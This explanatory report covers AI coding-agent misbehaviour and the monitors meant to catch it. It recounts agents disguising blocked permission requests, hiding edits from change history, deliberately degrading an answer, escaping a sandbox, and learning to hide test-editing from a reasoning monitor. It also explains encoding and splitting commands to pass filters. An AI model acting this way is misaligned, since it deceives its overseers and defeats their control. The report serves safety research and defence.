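At Anthropic, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview tried to start a process with higher permissions than it had, and the automatic reviewer of its actions blocked the attempt. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried again with the request for higher permissions disguised. The reviewer, a model that judges what an action does, also blocked this second attempt, which a text filter might have let through.

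In two other cases, early versions of the model hid what they had done. One found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then took steps to keep its edits out of the project's change history. The other came across the exact answer to an estimation question by a method its instructions explicitly prohibited. It worked out its own answer instead of reporting this, and reasoned that its final figure shouldn't be too accurate.

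Anthropic reports that in under 0.001% of interactions in internal testing, the model appeared to know that an action was forbidden and then tried to conceal it. Its offline monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code sessions, and none by the final version of the model. The true rate could be higher, because the monitoring checks only a sample of much of its traffic and loses some of what it flags. Anthropic says the rate may also be higher in work where a cover-up is a more obvious option.

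*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports a far larger number because it counts a broader range of behaviour. The study used a model to judge 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and some from the researchers' own agents. It defined monitor evasion as weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission, such as by merging code into the main copy without authorisation or falsely claiming that a reviewing agent had approved it. In SWE-chat, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case.

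That is more than ten thousand times Anthropic's figure, but the two hardly conflict, because the study counts agents that openly skip a review, which Anthropic would not count as a cover-up. The study's figure also depends heavily on its judge. If the judge had wrongly labeled 1 in 100 harmless sessions severe, about half of the 1.9% would be false alarms. To guard against this, the researchers had a second model write a defense of the agent in every severe case before deciding whether to keep the verdict. Neither figure measures how often agents encode or split commands.

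### What gives a disguised command away

An agent usually has to plan an action before it can disguise it, and it tends to write the plan in ordinary language. If the ticket company's agent writes that the filter rejects the database name and that encoding the command should get it through, a monitor that reads the trace doesn't need to decode the command. This fails if the agent doesn't write down its purpose, and some models can leave it out.

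The monitor can also compare a command with the task. Fixing a rounding error in a refund should not involve a block of encoded text that the machine decodes and immediately executes. Even if the monitor cannot determine what the text contains, it can detect that nothing in the engineer's request calls for it. Such mismatches are harder to recognise when the request is vague, because almost any command could be part of carrying it out.

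Base64 loses much of its advantage if software decodes the text before passing it to the filter or monitor, which requires no key. Encoded text is also easy to find, because its characters occur in a recognisable pattern of frequencies, as Josefsson notes. But the software has to recognise the encoding, and the decoded text may itself contain encoded text. Split text has no encoding to reverse, so the check has to reconstruct what the program will assemble. Anthropic tells its action reviewer to judge the finished command when an agent writes a program that builds one out of pieces, and to treat several commands joined in one line as a single action.

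Anthropic tested this reviewer on 1,000 constructed attempts to send out private data, many of them obfuscated, and it missed 5.7%. That is a good result, but a developer generated the attempts, and an agent facing a real obstacle may try a method they don't include.

Reading the whole session helps most when the agent has already failed once. In OpenAI's case, the two disguised fragments might have looked like meaningless data to anyone who saw only the second attempt, but in the full session they come straight after a scanner has rejected a token. A blocked action followed by a less readable attempt at the same thing is suspicious whatever the encoding. After adding a monitor that follows the whole session, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the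 missed ones to be low severity. This is a rough test, because the model may not repeat its misbehaviour in a replay.

### Most encoded text is innocent

Flagging every command that contains base64 would produce far more alerts than reviewers could read. Web pages use base64 for small images, and security certificates and many settings files also contain it. The ticket company's agents make five million tool calls a month in ordinary coding sessions. If one call in 500 contains some encoded text, the rule produces 10,000 alerts a month. Reviewers who get through 50 a week would need almost four years to read one month's alerts. If five of those alerts were real, the reviewers would find one about every 40 weeks, and they would probably have stopped paying attention long before the first.

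A better rule depends on what happens to the text after it is decoded. A program that decodes an image displays it, but it is much less common for a machine to decode text and then execute it as a command, although some installation programs legitimately do this. Automatic decoding can rule out most of the remaining cases, since a certificate, for example, is easy to recognize once decoded. A model can then compare the rest with the task and pass on only the cases it can't explain. Each of these steps can also discard a real case, as Anthropic's second stage probably did, so the company should test the whole sequence with harmful encoded commands that look like routine maintenance.

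### METR's catalogue of incidents

Agents can disguise their actions in ways other than encoding, and single cases from two companies are too few to estimate how often they succeed. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. METR compiled it for its review of the four companies and adds new cases as it finds them.

| Where the incidents come from | Number |
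|---|---|
| METR's own tests of what models can do, on models that companies shared with it | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies in METR's review, anonymously | 2 |

METR scores each incident on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the task allowed, and deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Each scale has four tiers, defined by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within its task. In higher tiers, it defeats routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7, which is also the agent in seven of the incidents, ranks the incidents within each tier by how hard it would have been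 for a person to achieve the same thing or to reliably discover the deception.

The two scales rate overreach and deception separately. An agent that uses a stray token and mentions it in its final message has overreached without deceiving anyone, while one that invents a test result but stays inside its own folder has deceived without overreaching. In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent did some of both. In five, it took active steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look.

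None of the agents took effective steps to disable a monitor or to erase the evidence from the session record or other logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 if companies had applied it. The early Mythos Preview kept its edits out of the project's change history, so an engineer who checked only that history would not have found them. But the session record still contained the commands that kept the edits out.

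The incidents METR catalogued left evidence that could be found, which is encouraging, but a particular monitor might still have missed it. The result is also partly inevitable, because METR could not have catalogued an incident in which the agent had successfully erased its tracks. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

The selection limits the catalogue in other ways. METR chose the cases from its own tests out of more than 100 solutions that it had judged to be cheating, picking those it found most interesting after a quick review. For the public cases, a model searched documents, and METR kept every incident described in enough detail. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and it believes that most of the public cases happened during real use. But all 24 public cases come from two companies, and 21 of them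 from Anthropic, which publishes more about its models' failures than its competitors do. The numbers therefore can't be used to compare companies or to estimate how often agents misbehave.

Later findings have also weakened the claim about erased evidence. METR (2026) investigated a large incident from that summer and found small-scale falsification by agents in about 7% of the session records it evaluated. The agents had made one command appear in place of another.

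### Obstinacy or hostility

Much of a coding agent's job is finding ways around errors, such as a missing library, a failed connection or a test that needs a file that doesn't exist. When a filter rejects a command, the agent receives a message that may look much like any other error. So an agent that encodes the command and tries again may be treating the filter as another technical fault. It may also recognize the filter as a safeguard but bypass it anyway to finish the task. Or it may evade the filter because it objects to being monitored, even when the task doesn't require it.

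Hostility to oversight probably doesn't explain why OpenAI's agent split the token. The agent had a concrete use for it and told the user what it was doing, which a model trying to escape supervision would be unlikely to do. In another of OpenAI's examples, the same long-running model was simply stubborn. The company gave it a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on Slack, the chat service the company uses. The contest's instructions were to submit results on the public site GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and posted the results. Earlier models had given up on posting to GitHub when they met the same barrier.

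The Anthropic cases are less innocent. The model that disguised its request for higher permissions had just written that the block was appropriate, so it can't have mistaken the block for a fault. Anthropic's researchers also found patterns in the model's internal activity during these episodes that they associate with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion, even where the written reasoning was ambiguous. They took this to mean the model was aware it was being deceptive. But after a substantial investigation, Anthropic was fairly confident that the model was trying to complete its task by unwanted means and had no unrelated hidden goal.

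These two findings are compatible. A contractor who forges a safety certificate to finish a building on time can know that it is a forgery and still have nothing against safety inspectors in general. Most of the recorded cases fit this description. But the companies selected and interpreted nearly all of them, and a model that was hostile to oversight and good at hiding it would be the least likely to appear in their reports.

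Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which some agents went beyond their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended. The tests are weak evidence of why the agents did this, because the institute had given them internet access and turned off some of the developers' safety filters, and some of the prompts contained mistakes.

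The agent's motive determines which remedies can work. If the ticket company's agent is merely stubborn, the company can give it a test database, so it has no reason to look for another way in, and tell it to ask an engineer when something blocks it. Training can also help. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and that training them to remember kept them within bounds for longer. None of this would do much about an agent that remembers the instruction and wants to avoid supervision. Such an agent might behave well whenever it expected someone to check, and punishing it for the evasions a monitor catches could teach it to hide them better.

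According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to establish, after serious incidents, what motives lay behind the behaviour, whether particular training runs reinforced it, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. The researchers would need to run the models themselves, read complete session records, interview staff and search the training data. In the most thorough version, they would remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

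A company whose agent has just tried to reach a customer database can't wait that long. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager, it has made an honest mistake, somebody has hijacked it with planted instructions, or it has a goal of its own. In all four cases, Anthropic's immediate defence is to block the action before it runs.

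## Checking actions before they run

Checking an action before it runs need not delay the agent for long. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an experimental checker for coding agents that took a median of 3.2 seconds to reach a verdict, far less time than an engineer would need to restore an emptied database.

The ticket company can make every action wait for a verdict, make only risky actions wait, or let everything run and have a monitor read each session soon afterwards. The table assumes that each verdict takes 3.2 seconds and that 7.2% of actions count as risky, the share in an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use.

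| | Every action waits | Only risky actions wait | Nothing waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay in a session of 50 actions | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 12 seconds | None |
| Delay in a session of 2,500 actions | 2 hours 13 minutes | 10 minutes | None |
| The agent empties the live tables | The check can block it | The check can block it | The monitor can find it afterwards |
| The agent changes the expected refund to 39.99 | The check can block it | It runs without a check | The monitor can find it afterwards |

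Holding every action until a monitor has checked it gives the company a chance to stop the widest range of harm, but not all of it. The new refund figure may look like a legitimate correction when the agent enters it, and become suspicious only when the agent tells the engineer that it has fixed the rounding error. So the company would still want a monitor to read finished sessions. Checking every action is also expensive. A monitor reads a finished session of 50 actions once, but checking before each action means rereading the growing record every time, which adds up to about 25 times as much text. Reusing earlier computation greatly reduces the cost of much of that rereading, but does not eliminate it.

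If only risky actions wait, most of the delay disappears, but the protection depends on what the company counts as risky. A rule that holds any action connecting to an outside system would hold the reset of the live tables, but would let an edit to a test file run unchecked. The company could find a bad edit only by reading the session later.

If actions run without waiting for a check, the agent loses no time. But OpenAI aims to raise alerts within 30 minutes, and even an alert that fast would come too late to retrieve customer records the agent had sent out.

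Wu and colleagues compared their checker with a system that shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and leaves the agent to decide whether to undo them. In 102 tasks with destructive behaviour hidden in an ordinary tool, the agent undid something in 66, but 35.3% of the tasks still ended in harm, compared with 7.8% with the checker. The comparison is a little unfair to after-the-fact review because the agent reviewed its own work, and an independent monitor might have done better.

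Delay also affects whether people leave a check on. Trębacz and colleagues describe Codex users who tired of approving actions and switched to a mode in which the sandbox enforces no limits. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions were starting in a mode that skips permission prompts. A slow check may therefore prevent less harm than a faster but less accurate one.

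### Codex: a reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

By default, OpenAI's coding agent Codex works in a sandbox without internet access, where it can read files, edit those in its workspace and run local commands. It has to ask before doing anything else. In auto-review mode, a second agent answers these requests in place of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the triggers for review, including commands that need wider permissions, blocked network connections, edits outside the workspace and visits to new websites. Actions the sandbox already allows run without review.

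In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the seven denials. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user, who would otherwise have been interrupted 720 times.

The reviewer receives a shortened transcript containing the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, the relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact action the agent proposes. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing facts with read-only commands, though it rarely does. It weighs what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely damage, and it may approve a risky action the user explicitly requested. At launch, OpenAI used GPT-5.4 Thinking as the reviewer, set to reason only briefly.

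After a denial, the agent receives the reviewer's explanation and an instruction not to pursue the same result by another route. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn.

The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests from March 2026 that users had also approved. This shows that it seldom blocks requests users approve, but not how many of those requests the users should have refused. OpenAI measured recall on other data, including synthetic overeager actions such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations, of which the reviewer denied 90.3%. On the hard version of MonitoringBench, a benchmark for monitors, it rejected at least one action in 96.1% of the sessions.

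It also denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection attacks that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate falls to 90.2% when OpenAI includes destructive deletions and data tampering, though it considers most of the additional misses too minor to block.

Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on auto-review to stop a scheming model, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox. Auto-review also protects only the agents that use it, and OpenAI's research agents were running without it during a large incident in July 2026. In preliminary reruns, OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

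### Claude Code: a reviewer for certain kinds of action

Auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code sorts actions by type. Tools that only read or search run immediately, as do edits to files inside the project, which an engineer can inspect and reverse later. Everything else goes to a reviewer, including command-line instructions, web requests and new subagents. Both products would review the command that empties the live tables, but would allow the edit to the refund test without reviewing it first.

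The reviewer reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic gives it more than twenty rules against actions such as destroying data, disabling logs or searching for usable credentials. It checks the action against these rules, then against a short list of exceptions, and then determines whether the user authorised it. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised.

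Each review has up to two stages. In the first, the model answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it wants to block, a second stage looks at the same material again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026, when the reviewer was Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
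| 10,000 real tool calls by agents of Anthropic staff | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the first stopped. The 17% miss rate is about nine of only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set leaves out any that everyone overlooked.

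In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For instance, it treated a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic reworded the reviewer's instructions to correct this, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

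Anthropic nevertheless made auto mode the default on several plans in August, and by November interactive sessions on every plan started in it, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Part of the justification was a study of 1,053 paid testers. During each tester's session, the research company replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were working on code that wasn't theirs, so they had less to lose than real users. But users approve 97% of ordinary permission prompts, which doesn't suggest that they pay much closer attention.

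Outside testing improved the reviewer. In a pilot described in Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), evaluators inserted attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more facts about the agent's surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement extended to a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

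Anthropic also commissioned a comparison with Codex on prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol under auto-review. This is poor evidence that Anthropic's reviewer is better, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Claude models even with permission checks off. Auto-review had many more attacks to stop, and it cut the success rate against OpenAI's model from 19.03% to 5.83%.

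### Permissions that nobody wrote down

An independent test produced much worse figures for both products. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave agents 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24 actions that exceeded the permitted scope (54%), and Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%). Codex's reviewer blocked 7% of the forbidden actions and 10% of the permitted ones, so its verdicts did not help distinguish the two.

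In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files belonging to a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership. Of the 143 forbidden actions in the study, which also covered a third product, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the three reviewers' miss rates on the recorded actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the reviewers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents were given the rules and repeated the tasks, they proposed no forbidden actions.

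The benchmark leaves the rules out on purpose, and a reviewer can hardly enforce a rule it has never received, so the first set of figures reflects vague requests as much as bad judgement. But real requests are often vague too. Using a stronger model as the reviewer didn't reduce misses for Codex. It reduced them for Claude Code only because the stronger model refused to give second-stage verdicts, and the software treats a refusal as a block.

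Some of the remaining errors were bad judgement. Even with the rules stated, Codex's reviewer approved 16 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, nearly always on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible. For the ticket company, the easiest improvement may be a standing instruction that refund work must never touch the live database.

A command's text may also not show what it will do, even when nobody has tried to disguise it. Wu and colleagues give the example of a standard clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that isn't named in the command. Their checker runs the command in a sandbox without internet access, gives the reviewer a short report of what changed, and then keeps or undoes the result. Of their tasks with hidden destructive behaviour, 62.7% ended in harm under Claude Code's auto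 mode, compared with 6.9% when their checker replaced it. They designed those tasks around this weakness, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary work.

On a second benchmark, the report raised the cost per task from $0.017 to $0.019, and running an allowed command in the sandbox added about half a second. A trial run can't undo anything that leaves the sandbox, so the network has to be off. At the ticket company, the report would show an attempt to connect to the live database, which might be enough for the reviewer to block the command.

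### Making the check cheaper

Claude Code's two stages save money because more than 90% of harmless actions need only a one-word answer from the first. The second stage reuses almost all of the first stage's computation, since only the final instruction changes. The design works only if the first stage flags actions more readily than the second, because the second never checks an action that the first has allowed.

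Monitoring takes less computation when a small classifier, called a probe, replaces the second large model that reads the text. The probe checks for signs of harm in the monitored model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe with about 350,000 adjustable numbers on the activations of Beam, a model with roughly 500 billion, to detect when a user wants help with a cyberattack and when the model provides it. With both monitors set to flag about 5% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in long agent sessions, while the model Kimi K3 caught 72.7% by reading the text.

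With 64 people using the system at once, the probe reduced Beam's output by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first piece of text from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding a fifth processor to run the probe, separate from the four that ran Beam, cut the loss of output to 0.6%.

The probe takes a tenth of a second instead of three seconds, but it has an easier job than a permission reviewer. It was also trained on over a million passages labelled by the same procedure as the test, while Kimi K3 had only written instructions. The text-reading models did better than the probe on single requests outside a long session when false alarms had to be rare. Alfano and colleagues leave open whether the probe would work on a model that tries to evade it. Their test also doesn't show whether a probe can detect that an agent lacks permission, which depends on what the engineer allowed.

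Developers can combine probes with language-model monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites earlier work in which a probe screens everything and a language model examines only the cases where the probe's score is inconclusive. This achieved most of the language model's accuracy with little more compute than the probe alone. The paper also cites evidence that probes are better than language models at catching attacks written in cipher. A plausible reason is that the monitored model has to decode a message before acting on it, and the probe reads that model's internal activations. Probes would therefore be a useful supplement for detecting encoded commands.

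Many probes can also run on one model. Spanioli and David (2026), in *GateWatch*, ran 1,000 of these simple classifiers at once and kept 97–98% of normal output. The probes averaged about 80% accuracy on tasks with a small model, Gemma-2-9B, which is enough to pick out cases for closer review but far too low to block actions on their own. Fast probes also help only if the software can act on their results. *Undercurrent* (2026), which describes a tool for running probes on live models, distinguishes inline probes, which can halt the model while it is writing, from asynchronous probes, which only observe.

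### Whether the reviewer should read the reasoning

Suppose that before emptying the tables, the agent writes that this looks like the live database but that a reset is the quickest way to make the test pass. A reviewer that reads this needs no other evidence to block the command. Now suppose the agent writes that these are test tables and safe to reset. This could be an excuse, or the agent could have sincerely mistaken the live database for a copy, in which case a reviewer that believes it will repeat the mistake. Overeager and mistaken agents account for most of the recorded cases, and for them this risk seems a stronger reason to withhold the reasoning from the reviewer than the fear of deliberate manipulation.

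Anthropic has some evidence for withholding the agent's messages from the reviewer. When the reviewer also read those messages and the tool results, it did worse on the overeager actions. A version that saw only tool calls missed the fewest, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested. Anthropic added the messages and results together, so the test doesn't show which of them made the reviewer worse.

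It may be worth showing the reviewer the results of tool calls. A command that cancels a job by its number doesn't show whose job it is, but an earlier search result may. Yang and colleagues found that adding these results cut misses from 9% to 2% across a range of models when the rules were explicit, but didn't reduce misses overall when they weren't. Apollo Research adds that a reviewer with more to read costs more, takes longer and is more exposed to planted instructions.

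Anthropic's changes after the Apollo pilot suggest a compromise. When a command could discard unsaved work, the reviewer now sees the current state of the repository before the command runs, so it can get the facts it needs without relying on the agent's account.

The risk of persuasion also depends on when the review happens. OpenAI's testers misled auto-review into approving some commands, and a command runs as soon as it is approved. A misleading trace can also fool a monitor that reads the session afterwards, but that mistake can't let an action through because the actions have already run. The ticket company could therefore withhold the agent's reasoning from the check that protects its database and give it to the monitor that reads the finished session.

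## Experiments comparing monitors with and without the reasoning trace

A monitor usually catches more misbehaviour when it can read the agent's reasoning trace as well as its actions, but the gain varies between experiments. Adding the trace raised recall by 35 percentage points in one comparison and by only 6 in another. Some monitors did best when they received only selected parts of the trace.

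### A weaker model watches a stronger one

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues reported the best-known comparison in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025). They used GPT-4o to monitor a new reasoning model during a real training run on coding tasks at OpenAI. The new model was OpenAI's most advanced at the time and a much better programmer than GPT-4o. It had to add features to a program, and it earned a reward if the program then passed its tests.

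During training, the model discovered two tricks that worked on almost every task, though nobody had told it to cheat. It could make the program exit before all the tests had run, or make the testing software skip them.

The researchers gave GPT-4o the same instructions in two set-ups. In one, it read only the agent's tool calls and final output, and in the other it also read the agent's reasoning. To determine which sessions contained the tricks, the researchers searched the code for the text that each trick left behind. This search was good enough because they already knew what to look for. They also tried a smaller monitor, GPT-4o-mini.

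| Monitor and what it read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, actions only | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, actions and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-4o-mini, actions and reasoning | 17% | 6% | 12% |

Reading the reasoning cut the share of cases GPT-4o missed from 40% to 5%. An early exit can look like an ordinary line of code, but the agent often wrote down why it had added it. In one session, it noted that the real feature would be hard to build and that exiting was unnatural but might pass the tests. GPT-4o caught these extra cases without flagging indiscriminately. About 77% of its flags matched one of the two tricks, compared with 81% when it saw only actions, and some of the remaining flags were for other kinds of cheating.

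This supports using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, provided the weaker model is good enough. GPT-4o-mini often gave no verdict, so its 12% may reflect trouble with long instructions more than an inability to recognise cheating.

The 95% applies to two crude tricks that had spread through nearly all of the training tasks. The monitor also found rarer tricks, such as recovering a model answer from compiled code left in the task by mistake. Nobody knows how many of the rarer tricks it missed. In two cases Baker and colleagues examined where the monitor, GPT-4o, missed a known trick, it had identified the behaviour but treated it as acceptable. In one of them, this was apparently because the agent had also written some working code.

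### Training against the monitor

If a monitor can recognise a plan to cheat, a developer may be tempted to penalise the agent for writing one. Baker and colleagues tried this with a less advanced model. The model was able to edit the tests, but they instructed it not to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests and failed the originals. By this definition, the ticket company's agent would have cheated if it had changed the expected refund to 39.99 without fixing the fault.

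In this experiment the monitor read only the reasoning. Under ordinary training the agent soon learned to edit the tests, and it wrote about this so openly that by halfway through training the monitor caught nearly every case. The researchers then trained another copy that was rewarded only if the tests passed and the monitor flagged nothing. This agent cheated less often and produced more genuine solutions, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to almost zero. The agent would write about sensible ways to fix the program, then edit a test.

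The researchers could see what had happened because they had the original tests. A developer without such a check would see the pass rate go up and the number of flags go down, and would probably conclude that the training had worked.

A monitor that also read the agent's actions might have spotted the edited tests, so the experiment doesn't show that this kind of training defeats every monitor. More complicated cheating may also be hard to carry out without writing it down. Early in training the penalty was purely beneficial, but applying more of it caused problems. Since developers can't easily tell when the penalty starts to do harm, Baker and colleagues advised against putting strong pressure on the reasoning at all, even if this makes the model somewhat less capable or more expensive, a sacrifice they call a monitorability tax.

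Discarding flagged answers is gentler than penalising the agent for them because it leaves the agent unchanged. But midway through training, the ordinary agent often made 32 attempts without producing an answer that the monitor would accept. Even repairing faulty tasks can apply slight pressure, because if developers fix only the loopholes that the monitor finds, the agent can still earn rewards from the others. Baker and colleagues had seen no evidence of this effect but couldn't rule it out.

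### The score g-mean²

Recall alone is a poor way to compare monitors, because a monitor that flags every session has a recall of 100%. In tests it published in December 2025, OpenAI used a score called g-mean², which multiplies recall (the true-positive rate) by the true-negative rate, the share of harmless sessions that the monitor does not flag.

In the earlier example of 1,010 sessions at the ticket company, the monitor had a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%, so its score is 0.80 × 0.98 = 0.784. The table compares it with three alternatives.

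| Monitor | Bad sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Correct verdicts | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags anything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 1,000 | 99.0% | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 5 of 10 | 500 of 1,000 | 50.0% | 0.25 |
| The company's monitor | 8 of 10 | 20 of 1,000 | 97.8% | 0.784 |
| The same monitor, set to flag more | 9 of 10 | 60 of 1,000 | 94.0% | 0.846 |

Of the four monitors, the one that never flags anything has the highest accuracy, but its g-mean² is zero because it catches nothing.

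The coin gets 0.25 because it flags half the bad sessions and leaves half the harmless ones alone, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A monitor that flags sessions at random with any other probability *p* scores *p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is always lower, so 0.25 is the highest expected score for random guessing. A monitor that scores lower can still be useful. For example, one that catches 20% of bad sessions and never raises a false alarm scores only 0.20, but every session it flags is bad.

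The more sensitive setting has the better score, but the last row of the table shows that the company's reviewers would have to read 69 sessions instead of 28 to find one more bad session. The score gives the two rates equal weight however rare misbehaviour is, so it is suitable for comparing monitors in an experiment but not for choosing how readily a live monitor should flag sessions.

### What OpenAI's tests measure

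OpenAI's suite contains 13 evaluations of three types. Some test whether a monitor can predict a property of the model's output, such as whether the model cheats in its code. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions and test whether the monitor can tell which steps the model took. The rest change the model's instructions, such as by adding a hint that a professor favours answer B, and test whether the monitor can tell if the change influenced the answer.

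Scoring the hint tests has to allow for answers the model would have given without the hint. Suppose a model chooses B in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and in 80 of 100 with it. The hint then accounts for about 60 of the 80 B answers, but nobody can tell which 60. The monitor therefore gets full credit for true positives if it flags at least 60 of the 80, and half credit if it flags 30.

Chance can also make a useless hint look effective. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that the original method kept every problem on which the hint seemed to have any effect, and a useless hint will seem to have one about half the time. Their improved method selects problems using some of the runs and scores the monitor on the rest, so the same chance result can't both get a problem selected and inflate its score.

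The coding tests have a different weakness. In one of them, the model has to write a program within a length limit that is supposed to be impossible to meet, so any program that passes is counted as cheating. Outside researchers who recreated the test found that the limit was sometimes very tight but possible to meet. For one problem, the reference solution was 1,317 characters long and the limit was 96, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a valid program of 93 characters. A monitor that correctly judged this solution to be honest would be marked wrong. On the length tests, counting only clear cases of cheating raised the monitor's result by about 17 percentage points.

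These researchers also argue that only the tests of output properties measure how well monitoring detects misbehaviour. A model that mentions a professor's hint shows that it reports an influence on its answer, but it may be less likely to mention a stolen access token.

### What OpenAI found

In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that read only actions and final answers. Most of the leading reasoning models OpenAI tested were fairly easy to monitor. However, monitors did very badly on a test of whether models reveal that they are telling users what they want to hear.

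Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, probably because a longer trace puts more of the work into words. OpenAI therefore tried to get more evidence after the fact by asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything sketchy, while the original trace was still in its context. Monitors improved more when they could read the model's reasoning about the question than when they saw only its reply. The models were less candid in their replies to the user than in their reasoning. At the ticket company, an engineer could put such a question to an agent after a suspicious session, without having to do so for the thousands of sessions that raised no suspicion.

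Monitors made better predictions when they reasoned for longer, and their predictions improved faster with longer reasoning when they could see the agent's trace. Extra computing power therefore seems more useful for reading the agent's reasoning than for studying its actions alone.

#### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many approaches and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. OpenAI measured how easy two of its leading models were to monitor at different stages of this training. The scores rose at first and then changed little. This doesn't contradict the experiment by Baker and colleagues, because there the reward depended directly on the monitor's assessment of the reasoning. Two runs are also too few to predict the effect of much more training.

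One test of whether a monitor could tell that a model was deliberately underperforming did seem to show a late decline. Guan and colleagues later traced the decline to noise, because by then the model had almost stopped underperforming and the test was scoring ordinary mistakes. With the improved method, too few valid problems remained after about step 600 to report a score, so the test can't show whether the monitor got worse after that point.

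Training can also make reasoning traces less useful to a monitor even when no one grades the traces. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) rewarded models for doing the opposite of what their instructions asked. In one task, models were rewarded for exceeding the word limit in their instructions. They learned to exceed it nearly every time, sometimes writing three times the allowed length, while still reasoning in their traces about how to stay within it. Across three tasks and three models, a monitor that read the instructions and the reasoning flagged only 18% of the cheating on average.

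Counting the words in the output would have caught every breach of the limit. The experiment is therefore a strong argument against reading only the trace, but a weaker one against reading it alongside the output. It also helps to explain why cheating had been so much more explicit in the reasoning of OpenAI's model in 2025. That model often had to work out how to fool a particular set of tests, whereas writing too much takes no planning, so a model can learn the habit without reasoning about it.

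#### A smaller model that thinks for longer

A larger model does more computation for each word it writes, so it may need to put less of its reasoning into words. To test this, OpenAI trained a family of models, varying the computing power used in initial training by up to a factor of a hundred. It gave them all the same further training in mathematics, science and coding, then ran each at several levels of reasoning effort and compared models that were about equally capable.

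A small model that reasoned at length could come close in ability to a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. However, the small model uses more computation when it runs and is usually slightly less capable. It may also be slower, but OpenAI did not include speed in the comparison.

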